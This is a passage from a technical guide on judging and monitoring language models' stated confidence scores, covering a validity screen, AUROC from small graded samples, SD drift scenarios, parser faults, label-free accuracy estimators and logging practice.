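Cacioli's *Screen Before You Interpret* applies the same 95% limit to L, the rate of high confidence on errors, in the screen described earlier. Models whose confidence it classes as invalid fail. To pass, a model must have high confidence significantly more often on right answers than on wrong ones. The remaining models count as indeterminate. The results depend on the cut point in two other sets of data as well as in the 33-model study:

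| Source of the stated confidence | Cut point of 50 | Cut points of 90 to 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 models, up to 1,500 MMLU questions each | 24 fail | 28–29 pass |
| 20 of those models, another sample of up to 500 MMLU questions | 9 fail, 7 indeterminate | 14–15 pass |
| 11 older models on 10 question sets (110 combinations) | 94 fail | About half pass |

At a cut point of 100 the results reverse again, because most right answers fall below it. If a model's confidence fails at one cut point, a filter set there would be of little use, but the confidence may still be informative.

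Passing the screen is also weak evidence. Gemma 3 12B passes with a cut point of 95 on both MMLU samples, although its AUROC on the larger sample was only 0.505 (95% interval 0.473 to 0.534). A pass means only that the cut point separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and if an evaluator tries six cut points, a useless signal has six chances to pass. Cacioli also settled several of the screen's rules after seeing these data, so the results describe the models but don't test the screen.

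### Choosing between models

Spread is a poor way to choose a model. It rose with AUROC across Dai and Wang's six models, but among the 43 older models in the gastroenterology study, those with the widest spread were slightly worse than the rest at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 30 open models with the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. Across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, a larger spread in stated confidence was associated with a somewhat higher correlation between the two measures (a standardised coefficient of 0.19), but also with a larger numerical distance between them (0.78). The correlation is with the model's internal probability, not with correctness, so a model could have a high correlation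 and still be confident in its mistakes.

They advise operators not to use a model's stated confidence for fine-grained decisions if the numbers cluster at the top of the scale or have a low SD. If the numbers are well spread, operators should first check on graded examples that they are related to correctness or to internal confidence, because a high SD alone doesn't show that they are useful.

The test has to ask for confidence in the same form as the product does. Cacioli gave 20 of the 33 models 452 two-choice questions on topics such as attention, learning and social reasoning, and asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew almost all its right answers, so it failed the screen. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 96% of their wrong answers. Yet when the three models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU, their AUROCs were 0.769,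 0.765 and 0.745, all above the 33-model average of 0.697.

The 1B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models showed the opposite pattern. They passed the screen when they had to keep or withdraw their answers, but their AUROCs on MMLU were between 0.50 and 0.57. Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between how well keep-or-withdraw decisions tracked correctness and the MMLU AUROC was −0.07, or +0.07 with the second MMLU sample.

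The two abilities may still be related despite these correlations. With 20 models, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily produce a result near zero, and half of the models made fewer than 35 errors on the two-choice questions, which adds noise. The two tests also differed in both questions and format, and either difference could explain the weak correlations. But an operator who picked a model by its keep-or-withdraw results would have learned almost nothing about its 0–100 confidence on MMLU.

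### When the SD changes over time

Suppose a model always states a confidence of either 90 or 60. Last month it stated 60 on 160 of 1,000 answers, which gives an SD of 11.0. This month it stated 60 on only 60 of 1,000 answers, which gives an SD of 7.1. With that many answers, chance would rarely move the SD by more than about a point, so something has probably changed.

The standard deviation (SD) of stated confidence doesn't show what has changed. All four changes below produce exactly the same confidence numbers, although the operator would want to respond to them differently. The operator doesn't know how many answers are right or wrong.

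| | Accuracy | Wrong answers at 60 | Right answers at 60 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 80% | 140 of 200 | 20 of 800 | 0.84 |
| Easier questions | 91% | 50 of 93 | 10 of 907 | 0.76 |
| Fewer errors on the same questions | 95% | 36 of 52 | 24 of 948 | 0.83 |
| A bolder model | 80% | 52 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 0.63 |
| A parsing fault | 80% | 52 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 0.63 |

**Easier questions.** Half of last month's questions were hard, and the model stated a confidence of 60 on 30% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones. This month only one question in seven is hard. The model hasn't changed, but its AUROC is lower because nearly half of its errors are now on easy questions, where it rarely states 60. The operator can detect this by calculating the SD separately for hard and easy questions. In both months, it is 13.7 for hard questions and 4.2 for easy ones.

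**Fewer errors.** The model still states 60 on about 70% of its wrong answers but makes far fewer of them, perhaps because the operator gave it better reference documents. The operator needs graded answers to confirm this. Changing the prompt can also change accuracy a lot. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text in a task that sorts news by topic, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 75% to 28%.

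An update to the model or the prompt may make the model bolder, so that it states 90 in many cases where it used to state 60. The operator can check for this by asking the model a fixed set of questions before and after the update and comparing its stated confidence on each one. The questions need an answer key, because a model that has learned to answer more of them correctly would also state higher numbers. The operator also needs to know how much the numbers normally vary between runs, since GLM-5's changed noticeably between Cacioli's two runs with the same prompt and settings.

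Model updates can raise or lower stated confidence. Cacioli compared Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 on questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. When the newer model was also wrong, mean confidence fell from 89.1 to 81.2. Prompt changes can also have large effects. Zhang and colleagues found that adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to a prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with internal probability. Across the 17 prompts Yang and colleagues compared, the share of combinations that failed Cacioli's screen at a cut point of 90 ranged from 19% to 60%.

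In the case of a **parsing fault**, the model is unchanged and still has an AUROC of 0.84, but the software fails to find the confidence in 625 of 1,000 responses and records 90 for each of them. The recorded data are identical to those of the bolder model, so grading every answer would not tell the two cases apart, but counting the parser defaults would. If the default had been 50, the SD would have risen instead, as it did for GPT-oss-120B.

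Such faults can appear suddenly after a small change. When Karmakar and Chatterjee used one paraphrase of the prompt, they could read a confidence number in only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's responses to the SST-2 sentences. With three other versions of the prompt, the share ranged from 29% to 100% across their five question sets.

A steady SD doesn't show that the model is still working well, either. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated several kinds of change in about 590,000 payment transactions and monitored a fraud detector without using the true outcomes. The monitoring caught every simulated change to the transactions themselves but missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Monitoring a chatbot could have the same problem if a company changed its refund rules. Customers would ask the same questions and the model would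 give the same answers with the same confidence, but many of those answers would be wrong.

### How much a small graded sample can tell

A graded sample measures discrimination directly, though not very precisely. The earlier 100-answer example has 80 right answers, 20 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.70. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a common approximation, gives a standard error of about 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.82. This interval excludes 0.50, the AUROC expected by chance, but is too wide to distinguish a mediocre signal from a good one.

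Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 errors. Because that model uses only two confidence levels, its AUROC depends only on the share of right answers at 90 (0.9) and the share of wrong answers at 90 (0.5). The standard error can therefore also be calculated directly:

½ × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 80 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = ½ × √(0.0011 + 0.0125) = 0.058.

In the Hanley–McNeil formula for the standard error of the AUROC, the wrong answers contribute 92% of the variance. Grading another 720 right answers would lower the standard error only from 0.060 to 0.050. Grading four times as many right and wrong answers would halve it.

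Real results can be less precise than the formula predicts. In the 33-model study, GPT-oss-20B and DeepSeek-R1 each made 20 errors on 250 natural science questions. GPT-oss-20B's AUROC was 0.709, with an interval of 0.592 to 0.810, which is about the predicted width. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.694, with a wider interval of 0.540 to 0.830.

Detecting a change is harder, because both months' estimates are uncertain. With 100 graded answers a month, the operator would probably notice a fall from 0.84 to 0.63, as with the bolder model. A fall to 0.76, as with the easier questions, would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

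Proving that a model gives high confidence to nearly all its errors also takes many errors. Cacioli's screen requires the lower end of the 95% interval for L to be above 0.90. If all n errors have high confidence, that lower end is n / (n + 3.84), so it takes at least 35 errors. The number rises quickly if a few errors have low confidence:

| Share of errors with high confidence (L) | Errors needed | Graded answers at 80% accuracy | Graded answers at 95% accuracy |
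|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 175 | 700 |
| 97% | 71 | 355 | 1,420 |
| 96% | 97 | 485 | 1,940 |
| 95% | 139 | 695 | 2,780 |

When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to keep or withdraw its answers, it kept 23 of its 24 wrong ones. That looks bad, but 24 errors are too few to be sure, so the model counted as indeterminate. Cacioli also simulated a model that keeps 97% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. That model failed the screen in 30% of runs with 40 errors and in 91% of runs with 150.

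The requirement applies only if the operator has to estimate L from graded answers. If almost no answers fall below the cut point, the operator can already see from the logs that the filter catches almost nothing. In other cases, the SD's main advantage is that it uses every answer in the log and so has little sampling error, but that does not make it a measure of discrimination.

### Estimating performance without answers

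Some methods use a model's confidence to estimate its performance on ungraded data. Most were designed for classifiers that output probabilities, but an operator could apply them to stated confidence.

The simplest confidence-based estimator uses a model's mean confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, tested this method on simulated data in which the mix of inputs changed. It often beat more complicated methods, but the best method depended heavily on the case.

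Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence:

1. Grade a set of answers and work out the accuracy.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of answers above it equals that accuracy.
3. On new, ungraded answers, take the share above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

On image and text classification, the threshold method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method is less suited to stated confidence because models state so few distinct values. More than half of the confidence numbers that Merdjanovska and colleagues got from Qwen3-32B on SST-2 were exactly 95. Moving the threshold from just below 95 to just above it would lower the estimated accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

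Confidence-based performance estimation estimates how many right and wrong answers lie on each side of a cut point. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) developed it for classifiers with two possible outputs. Applied to stated confidence, it would count each answer as partly right and partly wrong in proportion to its confidence, as Sadatsafavi and colleagues do with patients. In the 100-answer example, the 82 answers at 90 become 73.8 right and 8.2 wrong, and the 18 at 60 become 10.8 right and 7.2 wrong. Those counts give an AUROC of 0.67, close to the true 0.70.

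The estimate is close because that model is fairly well calibrated. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that their estimates are right on average only if the confidence is calibrated, and the earlier formula for AUROC makes the same assumption. If the confidence is not calibrated, the results can be far off. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests on MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 4B got 16% of the questions right, but its mean stated confidence was about 94%.

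In the month when the SD fell from 11 to 7, mean confidence rose from 85.2 to 88.2. The share of answers above the best threshold for Garg's method, which lies between 60 and 90, rose from 84% to 94%. The two methods therefore give accuracy estimates of 88% and 94% for that month. These are close to the true accuracy if the questions became easier or the model made fewer errors. If the model began stating higher confidence without becoming more accurate, or the parser failed, true accuracy is still 80%. No calculation based only on the recorded confidence can separate these cases, because the recorded values are the same in all of them.

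Grading one set of answers and recalibrating doesn't solve this permanently, because calibration usually gets worse when the mix of inputs changes (Kivimäki, 2025, *Confidence-based monitoring*). *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for adapting calibration to the new mix in classifiers that work on tables of data. The method assumes that the right answer to a given input stays the same, so it would still fail if the refund rules changed. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of change without some assumption about the change.

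The closest test with language models used the whole distribution of their confidence, not just its standard deviation. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) used other tasks with known answers to train a small model to predict a language model's accuracy on a new task from its pattern of confidence on that task. They tested four language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on 91 datasets. On average, the predictions were as accurate as estimates from grading 40 answers, but no method they tried was reliable in every setting.

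Fu and colleagues computed confidence from the models' answer probabilities, and they predicted accuracy rather than discrimination. So even a method that uses much more information than the SD and learns from graded tasks may reduce the number of answers an operator has to grade by only a few dozen.

### What to log

The SD alone is not enough to investigate a change. For each version of the model and prompt, an operator should also record:

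- **Raw outputs.** Software can read the wrong number as well as miss one. On 82 MMLU questions, Cacioli's software took DeepSeek-R1's confidence from the middle of its reasoning instead of its final answer. The two numbers averaged 82.0 and 87.4. Cacioli could measure the effect only because the full outputs were available, and it turned out to be small, with an AUROC of 0.769 before the correction and 0.766 after.
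- **Parser defaults and missing answers.** The operator should count these and leave them out of the SD. A sudden rise in either is a reason to check the software before the model.
- **Distinct values, and how often each occurs.** These show which cut points are available. Qwen3-32B used at most 12 values on any of the four datasets that Merdjanovska and colleagues tested.
- **Ceiling share, with its cut-off.** If the SD falls and the ceiling share rises, the model is giving top values more often. If the ceiling share stays the same, the lower numbers may have moved closer to the top.
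- **The cut point in use, and the share of answers below it.** If that share is close to zero, the filter is doing almost nothing, whatever the SD.
- **The number of graded errors.** An AUROC based on 1,000 answers may sound precise, but at 98% accuracy it rests on only 20 errors.
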